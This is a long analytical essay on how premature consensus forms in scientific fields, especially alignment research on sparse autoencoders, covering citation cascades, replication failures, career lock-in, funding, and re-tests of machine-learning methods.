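Articles that newspapers cover usually get more citations. The coverage may bring them to researchers' attention, or journalists may be good at picking important work. A 1991 study by the sociologist David Phillips and his collaborators used a strike at the *New York Times* to separate the two explanations.

The researchers first looked at articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1979. According to UC San Diego's announcement of the study, *Latest UCSD research shows importance of lay press* (1991), they compared each article that the *Times* had covered with others of the same type in the same issue. The covered articles received more citations in each of the ten years that the team followed, including 73% more in the first year after publication.

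They then looked at 1978, when a strike stopped the *Times* from selling papers for about three months. The staff still produced a reduced edition for the record, so they kept choosing medical articles to write about, but the public never saw the coverage. If the *Times* had only been picking articles that would have been cited often anyway, the ones it chose during the strike should also have received more citations. They received no more than the articles the paper had ignored, according to Dunwoody's account of the study in *Research on Reporting*.

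Phillips's team found that a few extremely popular articles did not account for the difference in 1979. When the team counted only citations in five leading journals, the advantage rose to 93%. So the newspaper also influenced specialists who published in those journals and could have judged the articles for themselves.

The strike comparison is good evidence that coverage itself made a difference, because the selection process continued while the publicity stopped. The university's announcement went too far in claiming that it "disproves" the rival explanation. The comparison covers only twelve weeks, so it rests on far fewer articles than the main one and could have missed a real difference. The editors might also have chosen differently for an edition with less space.

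More citations don't always mean more belief. Doctors may cite an article after a newspaper covers it because the story made them aware of it or because it persuaded them that the article matters, and we can't tell which from citation counts. Dunwoody prefers the second explanation. She describes a sociologist, Laurel Richardson Walum, who received more requests for information from other sociologists than from any other group after a *Times* story about her work, although Walum did not consider that work her most important. But the sociologists could have written to her because they hadn't heard of the work before.

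In 1979, newspapers were one of the few ways for busy doctors to hear about new research quickly. Alignment researchers can follow laboratories directly and may hear about a paper within hours, so extra publicity should make less difference to specialists and more to students and people in neighbouring fields. The medical articles were also chosen for coverage by an outside editor, whereas laboratories decide which of their own papers to promote and have reasons to prefer results that reflect well on their models or attract recruits.

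### Trying it on alignment researchers

Someone could run Huber's experiment on alignment researchers. Each would read the same unpublished paper, credited to a frontier laboratory, to an unknown group or to nobody, and say whether the evidence supported the main claim and whether they would build on it. A better version would plant a flaw, such as a missing baseline, and count how many readers in each group noticed it, because readers may reasonably expect more from a strong team, but its name shouldn't make them less likely to notice a flaw.

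To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the gap between Smith's name and no name, such an experiment would need about 50 people in each of two groups. This is feasible, since AE Studio recruited about 125 alignment researchers for its survey. Detecting the largest effect compatible with Nielsen's ratings, which is much smaller, would take about 1,300 people in each group, probably more than the experimenters could recruit from the field. A null result from alignment researchers would therefore rule out a large effect of prestige but not a small one.

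Laboratories could also repeat Phillips's test deliberately. If a company finished twenty interpretability papers in a year, it could randomly choose ten to announce immediately and publish the rest without promotion for the first six months. Comparing the two sets by citations, and by how many other groups tried their methods, would give a direct estimate of an announcement's effect. Companies would probably hesitate to delay publicity for their best papers, which are the ones for which the answer matters most.

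### How citations can manufacture authority

The experiments measure a single decision by each person, such as whether to download a song or reject a paper, but premature consensus builds up over years as people repeat what others have written. In a citation cascade, a claim gains apparent authority through repeated citation without new evidence. This resembles the information cascade of the formal models, except that people in an information cascade disregard their own evidence, while someone who cites a claim in an introduction often has none.

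Selective citation can quickly make balanced evidence look one-sided. Suppose one laboratory publishes data in favour of a claim and another publishes equally good data against it. Five review articles cite only the first laboratory, and twenty later papers each cite the first laboratory and all five reviews. The claim now has 125 supporting citations, 5 from the reviews and 120 from the later papers, and the contrary data have none, although the evidence is still one result on each side.

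In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Greenberg looked for this pattern in a real scientific literature. He studied the belief that beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis and injures those muscles. He collected every English-language paper in the PubMed database that addressed this belief, and found 242 papers connected by 675 citations. He then used social network analysis to find out which papers had become authorities and how.

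Greenberg distinguished three kinds of distortion. Citation bias is a tendency to cite papers that support a belief and ignore those that weaken it. Amplification happens when papers with no data on the question add citations in support of the belief, as the reviews do in the example above. Invention is citing a source for something it doesn't say, for instance by presenting a paper's hypothesis as an established fact. He found all three and concluded that together they had given the belief more authority than its evidence justified.

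Some of the support was also less independent than it looked. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, four of the most authoritative papers came from the same laboratory, and two of these used the same data without citing each other. The early negative results on SAEs have a milder version of this problem, because members of one Google DeepMind team co-wrote three of the four studies.

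The blog post's summary of Greenberg's paper is itself distorted. It places the muscle damage in Alzheimer's patients, but the belief Greenberg studied was about patients with inclusion body myositis. Anyone who relied on the summary would have passed on a claim that Greenberg did not study. The error was presumably honest, made easier by the mention of Alzheimer's disease in the paper's abstract, and it arose in a single retelling.

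Selective citation can be unintentional, because papers that don't fit a settled view are harder to remember. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher on children's language problems recalls giving talks that cited three twin studies, all of which had found a strong genetic component. A fourth study disagreed, and the researcher left it out for a year or two without noticing, despite knowing the results well and having worked with the people who produced them.

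Greenberg also found the distortions in the text of grants from the US National Institutes of Health, obtained under freedom of information law. Applicants sometimes used the distortions to justify their requests for money, according to the summary in Good Authority's *bias in citation networks*. A distorted belief can then help secure funding for further research that assumes it.

Greenberg studied only one belief, so his work shows that citation cascades can occur in a scientific literature but not how common they are. A belief with unfounded authority can also turn out to be true. Anyone who repeats the analysis has to judge which papers contain relevant data and which of them weaken the claim, and someone who already doubts the claim may judge differently from someone who believes it.

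### Citations after a failed replication

Once a claim has failed a test, researchers should cite it less, or at least mention the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, checked whether they do, using the results of three large projects that had repeated published experiments. *Pandora's Box* reports that 39% of the repeated psychology studies produced a significant effect the second time, as did 61% of 18 economics studies and 62% of 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*.

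Times Higher Education reported an analysis of 80 replications in which papers that failed to replicate were cited about 16 times a year more than papers that replicated. In *Nature* and *Science* the difference was about 40 citations a year, but that figure compares only eight failures with thirteen successes, so one or two famous papers could have strongly affected it. The gap did not shrink after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

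The economists suggest that journals relax their standards when a result is interesting, which UC San Diego's announcement, *A New Replication Crisis*, describes as a trade-off between interest and reliability. Experts were good at predicting which studies would replicate, so reviewers could presumably have spotted many of the weak ones. The explanation would also account for the extra citations, because people cite surprising results. If it is right, surprise makes a paper both riskier to publish and more cited, and the unreliability itself does not cause the extra citations.

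Later work is more encouraging about correction. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that a published failure was associated with an average 14% drop in citations, and that the drop grew over time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy may have missed this gradual decline because they had fewer papers and the replication projects were still fairly recent. The drop is small, though, since a paper that would have had 50 citations a year would still get 43.

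The pattern also varies between fields. Systems biologists build mathematical models of living cells, which other scientists can try to rerun. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that, among models published from 2013 to 2020, the reproducible ones received about 30% more citations, although the advantage was less certain for earlier years. A likely reason is that people cite these models because they want to use them, which they can't do if a model doesn't run, whereas a psychologist can cite a striking experiment without needing its result to replicate.

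Alignment methods combine features of both. Researchers reuse code and trained models, which should reward work that others can reproduce. But an SAE can run perfectly and produce readable features without being useful for safety, and reuse alone wouldn't expose that. Researchers repeatedly found features similar to those in the original SAE experiments, and the dispute was over what those features were good for. A paper can correctly cite *Towards Monosemanticity* for the existence of readable features, but citing it as proof that SAEs reveal what a model is thinking goes beyond the source. An ordinary citation count doesn't distinguish between these uses.

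Contrast-consistent search is closer to a failed replication, and at least one paper still credited it with extracting a model's beliefs two years after Farquhar and colleagues published their tests. One such citation is an anecdote, and evidence of a cascade would require knowing what share of all later citations make the same claim.

### Safety and ethics researchers who rarely write together

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the largest published map of collaboration in the field, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often researchers on AI safety write papers with researchers on AI ethics, who concentrate on present harms such as biased decisions. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then linked authors who had written together,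 leaving out anyone with only one paper.

Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, a measure called homophily. Of all pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected through at most five steps of co-authorship, compared with the 21.5% expected if the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

The figure of 83.1% probably exaggerates the divide. Authors got their labels from the keywords in their own papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label from the paper they share. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the connection between authors and their papers. A cleaner test would label people by their earlier work and then look at whom they wrote with next.

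The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics communities, compared with 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Roytburg and Miller present the 58.0% figure as a sign that contact depends on a small elite, but most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have a great many co-authors, rather than from the split between safety and ethics.

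Even a perfect measure of this split would provide little evidence about premature consensus. A cascade can spread more easily in an insular community, because its members see the same choices and hear fewer objections from outside. But specialists can also be insular because their questions are technical, and they may still test their claims well. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't show what people read or whom they cite. The important disputes over SAEs also took place within interpretability, between people whom this study would place on the same side.

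The data also miss much of the relevant literature because Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and industry technical reports. Anthropic published its two best-known SAE papers on its own website, and Google DeepMind's team announced its negative results in an online post. A map made only from conference proceedings would omit both the papers that made SAEs popular and the post that did most to end their popularity.

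### How to trace a claim about an alignment method

A study like Greenberg's would suit the question better, because it follows one claim instead of a whole field. A good candidate is the claim that the features an SAE finds are the concepts the model uses. It is specific enough to trace, and evidence for and against it has appeared since 2024.

The first step would be to collect everything that states the claim, including forum posts, laboratory announcements and course materials as well as papers. Two people would independently record whether each item contains data on the claim and whether those data support it. They would code each citation the same way, recording whether the citing text repeats, qualifies or disputes the claim. A second coder is worthwhile because the coding depends so much on judgement, and Navaie's pilot on independent verification had only one. *Micropublications*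 proposes a standard format for such records that links every claim to its supporting statements and data, so that a reader can follow a chain of citations back to an experiment or find that it doesn't lead to one.

To measure citation bias, the researchers would need to know how often people would cite contrary results if they cited evenly. Suppose six supportive and four contrary papers were available, and later papers cited these ten 200 times in all. Even citation would give the contrary papers 80 citations, so if they received 20, they got a quarter of their share. The comparison has to allow for age, because a paper can't cite results that came after it, and for quality, because a weak experiment deserves fewer citations whichever side it supports.

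Amplification is easier to measure. The researchers would count how many new citations each year came from papers that tested the claim and how many from papers that only mentioned it. Most citations in any field are mentions, so a high number of mentions would mean little without a comparison. The study should therefore also trace a claim that has held up, such as that linear probes can detect a labelled property. If both claims spread in the same way, ordinary citation habits would be enough to explain the pattern.

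Detecting invention takes more careful reading. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* distinguishes simple mistakes in a reference, such as a wrong date, from quotation errors, where the citing paper misstates what the source found. People find quotation errors hard to spot, but alignment research has an unusually clear test case. Templeton and colleagues wrote in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that their work did not show any features to be useful for safety. Citing that paper as evidence that SAE features are useful for safety contradicts its text, and a coder could recognise this without settling any scientific dispute.

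The study could also look for people who cite papers they know only secondhand. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes a method for finding authors who learn about a source from an intermediate paper and then cite only the source. The method looks for text and reference lists that closely match those of the intermediate paper. If dozens of introductions describe SAEs in nearly the same words and cite the same works, probably only a few of their authors read the evidence independently.

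Dates would matter most for telling a cascade from a reasonable bet. There was little contrary evidence before 2024, so enthusiastic citations from that period would not be evidence of a cascade. The most useful citations to study are those from early 2024, when unfavourable findings about SAEs began to appear, to March 2025, when Google DeepMind's team published its own. The case for a citation cascade would be weak, however popular SAEs became, if citations to the unfavourable findings grew in step with the number of such findings and later papers repeated the original qualifications. If those findings went almost uncited until a famous team agreed with them, Potts's account of how opinion changed would have much better support than his own recollection.

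## Jobs, money and what alignment researchers say about their field

A research method can become hard to drop once people's jobs depend on it. A laboratory sets up a team to work on a method that looks promising. The team trains newcomers, publishes tools that make the method easy to use, and a few years later hires some of the people it trained. Each step may be sensible, but by the end most people with the relevant skills have a reason to want the method to succeed. This is lock-in, in which people stay with an early choice because switching has become difficult.

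### Teams, training, tools and hires

The teams that adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were formed to understand what happens inside a model, and SAEs were one way of doing that. Arb Research's third annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic. One covers interpretability, and none has SAEs in its name. A team formed around a problem can change its method without losing its reason to exist, which makes lock-in less likely.

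There is little evidence about the effect of training. Many newcomers enter the field through MATS, which pairs them with experienced mentors. The 2023 edition of the survey, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, judged that MATS worked well on average and noted that it had just received $185,000 from one funder and still needed more. Newcomers presumably learn their mentors' methods, as Potts's impression of junior researchers in 2024 suggests. But showing that training prolonged the popularity of SAEs would require counting projects by method and year, including the years after the negative results.

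Tools can keep a method in use after its reputation has suffered. Arb Research's list of 2025 work on extracting what models know includes CCS-Lib, a Python package for contrast-consistent search, two years after Farquhar's team showed that the method often finds something other than knowledge. The package's developers may still have taken the criticism seriously, since a package also makes a method easier to test. Critics of SAEs relied on Gemma Scope for their tests.

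The clearest record of a hire spreading a method, in this case reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). Richard Ngo, who also objected to DeepMind's emphasis on practical payoff, worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI. In his account, DeepMind paid little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued for them. Irving helped start DeepMind's first large language model in 2020 and later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Jan Leike, another early advocate of RLHF, has worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the same people were involved in adopting RLHF at more than one of these companies, so its adoption by all three does not amount to three independent endorsements.

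A method that spreads through hires can still be good. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, recalled that he had expected Sparrow's training to fail because it seemed too easy, but that it worked. Irving's colleagues could see the result for themselves within a project or two, while SAE researchers could not.

Researchers also move away from the methods they became known for. Hoagy Cunningham was the lead author of the independent SAE paper of 2023, and by 2025 he was lead author of a paper on making safety classifiers cheaper by reusing a model's own activations. Publishing negative results doesn't seem to have excluded people from the field either. Kantamneni and Engels led the comparison of SAEs with ordinary probes. Kantamneni later co-wrote Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders, and Engels co-wrote DeepMind's new strategy. But these are prominent researchers, and a student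 who published an unwelcome result and then couldn't find a job wouldn't appear on later papers like these.

### How many people work on each agenda

Arb Research's survey covers papers and posts from December 2024 to November 2025, and estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on most of the agendas it includes. Two people who each spend half their time on an agenda count as one FTE.

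| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding (SAEs and close relatives) | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring concepts inside a model | 50–100 | 11 |
| Activation engineering (steering) | 20–100 | 15 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 10–100 | 17 |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) | 10–50 | 18 |
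| Control (containing models that may be hostile) | 5–50 | 22 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 | 6 |

These are informed guesses. Arb Research's staff say they are specialists in almost none of the agendas and spent about two hours on each. According to the survey's *Methodology* page, they used only public information, had ten friends review the draft, and asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew.

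The same person can also appear under several agendas. The survey has fourteen entries on methods that look inside a model, whose estimates add up to between 384 and 934 FTEs. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda estimated the size of mechanistic interpretability at "a couple of hundred people". Some of the fourteen entries fall outside that field, but the total probably still counts many people more than once.

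The estimate of 30–60 FTEs for *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), the approach DeepMind's team turned to after SAEs, looks particularly doubtful. Its entry has the same FTE range and the same ten names as a catch-all entry for "other interpretability". The names include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, neither of whom seems likely to test probes on practical tasks. The survey's staff may have split one entry in two and kept the old estimate for both, so the figure is poor evidence of how many people followed DeepMind's team.

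### Comparing the 2024 and 2025 editions

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated that 10–50 FTEs were working on SAEs, and a year later the estimate was 50–100. These ranges allow anything from no growth to a tenfold increase. The 2024 figures are even rougher, because the compilers spent about an hour on each entry. The review put one small group at 1–10 FTEs, and a researcher from that group commented that the true average for the year was 2.

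The lists of outputs suggest that the share of work on SAEs hardly changed. The 2024 edition has 17 outputs under SAEs out of about 300 links, and the 2025 edition has 44 out of about 800, which is between 5% and 6% in both years. SAE research grew, but so did the field, by roughly 20% a year according to the survey's staff, who also searched more widely for the 2025 edition. If researchers were quickly abandoning SAEs, the share should have fallen. But the 2025 edition covers nearly four months before DeepMind's announcement in March, and papers often take months to appear, so it could have missed much of a decline.

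Counting papers also counts critics as supporters. The 44 outputs include Kantamneni's unfavourable comparison and papers such as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A bad result about a popular method can attract researchers to it for a while, because it gives them something to explain.

The researchers whom the survey associates with SAEs changed more than the amount of SAE work did. The 2024 edition named ten researchers as examples, including Nanda and two of his DeepMind colleagues, and the 2025 edition named nine. Only Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, is on both lists. This is consistent with leading researchers leaving SAE work while newer ones continued it, but the lists are only samples, and Nanda still co-wrote at least two of the 44 outputs.

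### Following the money

Public funding records are most informative about the agendas that needed outside money. For 2023 and 2024, the 2024 edition lists announced funding of about $2.6 million for interpretability at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, $737,000 for work on causal explanations of models, and $74,000 for Simplex, a small group that studies how models represent the world. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), it gives the amount as "N/A. Millions?" The 2025 edition describes the funders of SAE work as roughly everyone, including the frontier laboratories, and no longer collects amounts.

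Laboratories pay for their own research and seldom publish what each project costs, so the biggest spending on SAEs isn't public. By Potts's estimate, the computing for Gemma Scope alone would have cost about three to five times all of Simplex's announced funding for two years. The comparison shows that SAE researchers had resources that some rivals lacked, but not that money made SAEs popular, since laboratories also spend more on work they already believe in.

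Outside money often goes to groups, which can then change their methods. Nora Belrose appears in the 2024 entry for EleutherAI, and a year later she co-authored several papers on SAEs, some of which developed related methods while others reported problems with SAEs. Investors' money can be flexible too. The 2024 edition listed Goodfire, a for-profit interpretability company, under SAEs, while the 2025 edition lists it among the funders of causal explanations, a competing approach. A call for proposals that named SAEs would create a stronger incentive to use them, because applicants would have to do so to qualify.

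Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for Arb Research's 2025 survey and also funds many of the agendas in it, including SAE research. This link is worth disclosing, but it isn't evidence of bias, and few other organisations would pay for such a survey.

### What researchers say and where they work

Nanda called SAEs "now a really big deal in mech interp" in July 2024, in a discussion titled *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed*. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post sceptical about the state of alignment research, had already described mechanistic interpretability as probably the field's most broadly respected direction. Both remarks are about what other people valued.

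AE Studio's 2024 survey is better evidence because it asked researchers for their own views. Interpretability was near the top of respondents' list of promising directions, which broadly matches the large number of people Arb Research counts in that area. But nobody knows how many eligible researchers saw AE Studio's forum posts and ignored them, so the survey has no meaningful response rate. People with strong opinions about the field's direction may have been more likely to answer.

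Researchers' stated preferences match the distribution of jobs less well outside interpretability. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work on adjusting models' behaviour through training, which includes RLHF. That is more than work on any interpretability agenda, although these methods did not top AE Studio's list. The difference may come from whom AE Studio asked. Many people who do this work train commercial products and may not think of themselves as alignment researchers or read alignment forums. A better survey would ask the same people what they work on, how likely they think it is to succeed, and what they would work on if pay and job prospects were equal.

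A researcher can honestly believe that a field is too popular and still work in it. By July 2025, Nanda thought mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research, but he also thought it still needed people, and he continued to lead a team in it. Someone with years of experience in interpretability may do more good there than as a beginner elsewhere, even if the next newcomer should choose something else.

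### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

The best-known argument that careers distort alignment research is about which problems people choose. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares most researchers to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

In Wentworth's example, two graduates join a training programme. Alice works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, and Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard but has no results, and she leaves for another kind of work. Bob has some small results, so he stays and funders keep supporting him. Neither has behaved badly, but the field has lost the person working on the problem Wentworth considers harder and more important.

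An invented example shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one, and each year 20% of the first group and 80% of the second continue. After one year 10 and 40 remain, and after two years 2 and 32. The easy problem then has 94% of the remaining researchers, although nobody has changed their mind about which problem matters more. Wentworth's model predicts only where people end up, and he accepts that the easy problem could also be the right one to work on.

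He adds a psychological explanation, which has much less support. He thinks that when researchers reach the hard part of a problem and can't see how to make progress, they reflexively turn away and then invent a justification. Any reason a researcher gives for working on something easier then counts as a rationalisation, so no answer could prove him wrong. He admits that he is speculating about other people's thoughts and that they will find this unfair. He also blames recruitment through university clubs, which in his view brings in students without the technical background to make progress on hard problems. He would rather recruit people with the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate.

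Readers disagreed sharply about the post. One later reviewer found its account of recruitment insightful. Another wrote that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, including the technical background of people in MATS, and that much of what he criticised was "correct prioritization by tractability". If one problem matters ten times as much as another but a year's work is a hundred times less likely to solve it, a researcher should usually work on the less important one. That reply assumes the easier work is of some use. Wentworth disputes this, and his selection model can't settle it.

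Wentworth's argument doesn't explain the SAE episode very well. Linear probes were easier to use than SAEs and took much less compute, so a field that simply preferred easy work should have preferred probes. The argument fits better if "easy" means likely to produce something to show, because an SAE gives a researcher thousands of readable features. Wentworth was kinder to interpretability than to most alignment research. In the comments on his post, he called 90% of interpretability work "crap" but thought the pressures on what became popular there didn't seem too bad.

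### Working for a frontier laboratory

Ngo's charge is more serious because it concerns researchers' honesty as well as their choice of problems. He argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic convinced themselves that making models more capable was good for safety, and that the term "alignment research" came to cover almost anything a lab wanted to do.

RLHF is Ngo's main example. Its advocates presented it as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people can't check. It also proved very useful for building chatbots. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Arb Research lists several 2025 papers on debate and similar schemes, so Ngo goes too far when he says that the next step in supervision more or less never came. But these projects are tiny compared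 with the effort that goes into training chatbots.

RLHF's commercial value is well documented, and it gave companies a reason to hire people to work on RLHF whether or not the method would ever help supervise more capable systems. The motives of the people they hired are less clear. Ngo notes that alignment researchers at all three companies first built larger language models and then applied RLHF to them. He considers this significant evidence that they were insincere when they called language models a safer route to advanced AI. But sincere researchers might have done the same, because they needed a capable model to test their methods on, and the same few people helped shape the work at more than one company. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo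 disagrees, partly because of the comparison with GPT-3.

Ngo's best evidence about motives is about himself. He writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had once downvoted a post criticising the field's relations with AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. These admissions are against his own interest, which makes them more credible than his guesses about colleagues. But they describe only one person, who has since become a critic and may remember his earlier motives as worse than they were.

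Others in the field make the broader claim that alignment researchers are too hopeful because so many of the most able work for companies that profit from hope. Arb Research's figures give some idea of the pressure on these researchers. Safety staff make up less than 5% of employees at each of the five large AI companies it compares, so they depend on colleagues with other priorities. However, most of AE Studio's respondents were not hopeful and thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment. AE Studio's published takeaways don't compare employees of AI companies with other researchers, so they can't show whether working for these companies makes people more hopeful. Even a difference between the two groups would be hard to interpret, because hopeful people may be more willing to join an AI company.

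Lab employees also have a reason to be candid about weak results. Nanda told Wiblin that he wants DeepMind's safety team to tell the company's decision-makers when an alarming demonstration turns out to be harmless, so that they believe the team when a demonstration is a real cause for concern. A team that oversold its methods would lose this credibility as soon as someone tested those methods.

### DeepMind's change of course and the limits of lock-in

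DeepMind's interpretability team had built much of its reputation on SAEs, yet it published results against the method and cut back its own work on it. If lock-in were simple, the team should have been among the last to give up on SAEs. Nanda later said publicly that his whole field was probably too popular, even though saying so is unlikely to have helped him recruit.

The change was easier for the team than it would have been for many others. Its members had permanent jobs at a rich company, and people who understand activations can switch to probes and steering without starting again. A doctoral student halfway through a thesis on SAEs has much less freedom to switch. Prominent researchers may therefore be able to leave a topic easily while those who followed them into it are locked in.

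Nanda thinks the field of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from models, should be called "knowledge suppression", because its methods mostly hide what they claim to delete. He compares a model's memory to a database. Researchers can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by adding a new record that overrides the old one, but the altered model may also say Barack Obama was born in Rome if the question follows a mention of the tower. An unlearning method that adds an instruction never to mention Paris leaves the original record in place. Anyone with full access to the model can then break the suppression fairly easily, which is dangerous if the hidden knowledge concerns biological weapons.

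Unlearning still had an estimated 10–50 FTEs in 2025, with support from groups including Coefficient Giving, the MacArthur Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Several of the papers that Arb Research lists under unlearning expose this weakness or try to repair it, so some of the money is paying for tests that the method needs. A headcount doesn't show how much, so the continued support might still be lock-in.

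Publication records could show whether ordinary SAE researchers were as free to drop the topic as DeepMind's team was. Someone could check what everyone who published on SAEs in 2024 was working on in 2026, separating laboratory staff from students and academics. If students stayed with SAEs much longer than laboratory staff with similar experience, lock-in would be a plausible reason, but interviews would still be needed to rule out that the students stayed because they thought SAEs could be fixed.

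## Whether alignment is more prone to this than mainstream machine learning

Researchers elsewhere in machine learning also compete for jobs, copy famous groups and grow attached to their own methods. But most of them train on standard datasets and report scores that anyone can compare, while interpretability researchers largely lacked shared tests in 2024. Several careful re-tests suggest that the rest of machine learning still had plenty of trouble with premature consensus, so missing tests are probably not the main cause.

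### Image generators and image search

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and other researchers soon published versions that were supposed to work better. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared five of these with two versions from the original paper. They tried 100 combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, for each version on each of four image datasets. They then retrained each version 50 times with its best combination for each dataset, using different random starting points. Most versions reached similar scores with enough tuning, and the researchers found no evidence that any of the five newer ones consistently beat the better of the original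 two.

Unequal tuning can make a new method look better than an old one when the two are equally good. Suppose the error of each method varies from one setting to the next, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of five settings will typically have an error of about 48, and the best of 100 about 35. A team that tries 100 settings for its own method and five for the old one will report a large gain, even if everyone on the team is honest.

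One variant, the Wasserstein GAN, did better than the team's conclusion suggests. Its average score beat that of Goodfellow's better version on all four datasets, barely on handwritten digits but by a wide margin on faces (41 against 55, where lower is better). But it was more sensitive to its settings, so someone with little computing time might still have preferred the old method.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search. By 2019 many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) compared 14 methods using the same network and the same amount of automated tuning, then trained each ten times with its best settings. The 2006 method ranked a correct match first more often than any of the others on photographs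 of birds. It was three to four percentage points behind the best method on cars and shop products.

The low scores for the old method seem to go back to one 2016 paper. Its implementation used half as many pairs of images as there were images in each batch, so a batch of 32 supplied only 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later papers repeated the 2016 numbers instead of running the old method themselves. This citation cascade spread a bad baseline through a field with three standard datasets. Most papers had also picked their best model by looking at the test data, which raises scores over time even when the methods have not improved.

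The re-test's results also depended partly on its own settings. One of the newer methods did poorly with batches of 32 images, but caught up with the rest on bird images when Musgrave and colleagues raised the batch size to 256.

### Changes to the Transformer

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of proposed improvements to the Transformer inside one codebase at Google. They compared each with a standard model of 223 million parameters on pretraining, three language tasks and translation. Most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were small changes, made the model bigger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

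That last group is hard to interpret because Noam Shazeer and William Fedus, who had invented some of the modifications, also co-authored the re-test, and people usually know how to get the best out of their own ideas. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and the six who replied all said it was correct. But the team deliberately kept the hyperparameters fixed, so an idea that needed different settings would have looked worse than it was.

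Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer ideas and a model of 1.2 billion parameters. The paper counts 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline. Of the other 19, six scored better than the baseline on 12 tasks, six scored worse and seven were indistinguishable from it. With 19 comparisons, about one would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so the team required a p-value below 0.05/19, or 0.0026. Two modifications passed, but one of them failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

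The other, called Softpick, improved the average score by 0.9 points. Even that result depends on the team's choice to estimate random variation from three runs of the baseline. When the team compared those runs directly with three runs of Softpick, the probability was 0.0053, which would miss the stricter threshold.

Mainstream machine learning researchers, like interpretability researchers, sometimes trust an internal metric that tracks usefulness badly. Language model designs are often judged by their loss. The study also found that one modification had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its accuracy on the 12 tasks was 16 points lower.

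The Transformer story is the opposite of the SAE story in one respect, though, because the people who trained large models mostly ignored the improvements that researchers kept publishing. Narang and colleagues set out to explain why so few of these modifications had caught on. Inflated claims are common in that literature, but they didn't create a consensus because so few people acted on them.

### Faster optimisers

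The same thing happened with optimisers, the rules by which training adjusts a model's weights. AdamW has been the standard for years, although many papers have claimed that other optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten rivals against AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, and tuned every optimiser, including AdamW, with equal care.

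Several of the earlier papers had used a training recipe borrowed from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, so a claimed twofold speedup could be entirely due to a badly tuned baseline. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage of the best ones fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A 1.1-fold speedup reduces the training data needed to reach a given loss by 9%, whereas a twofold speedup would halve it.

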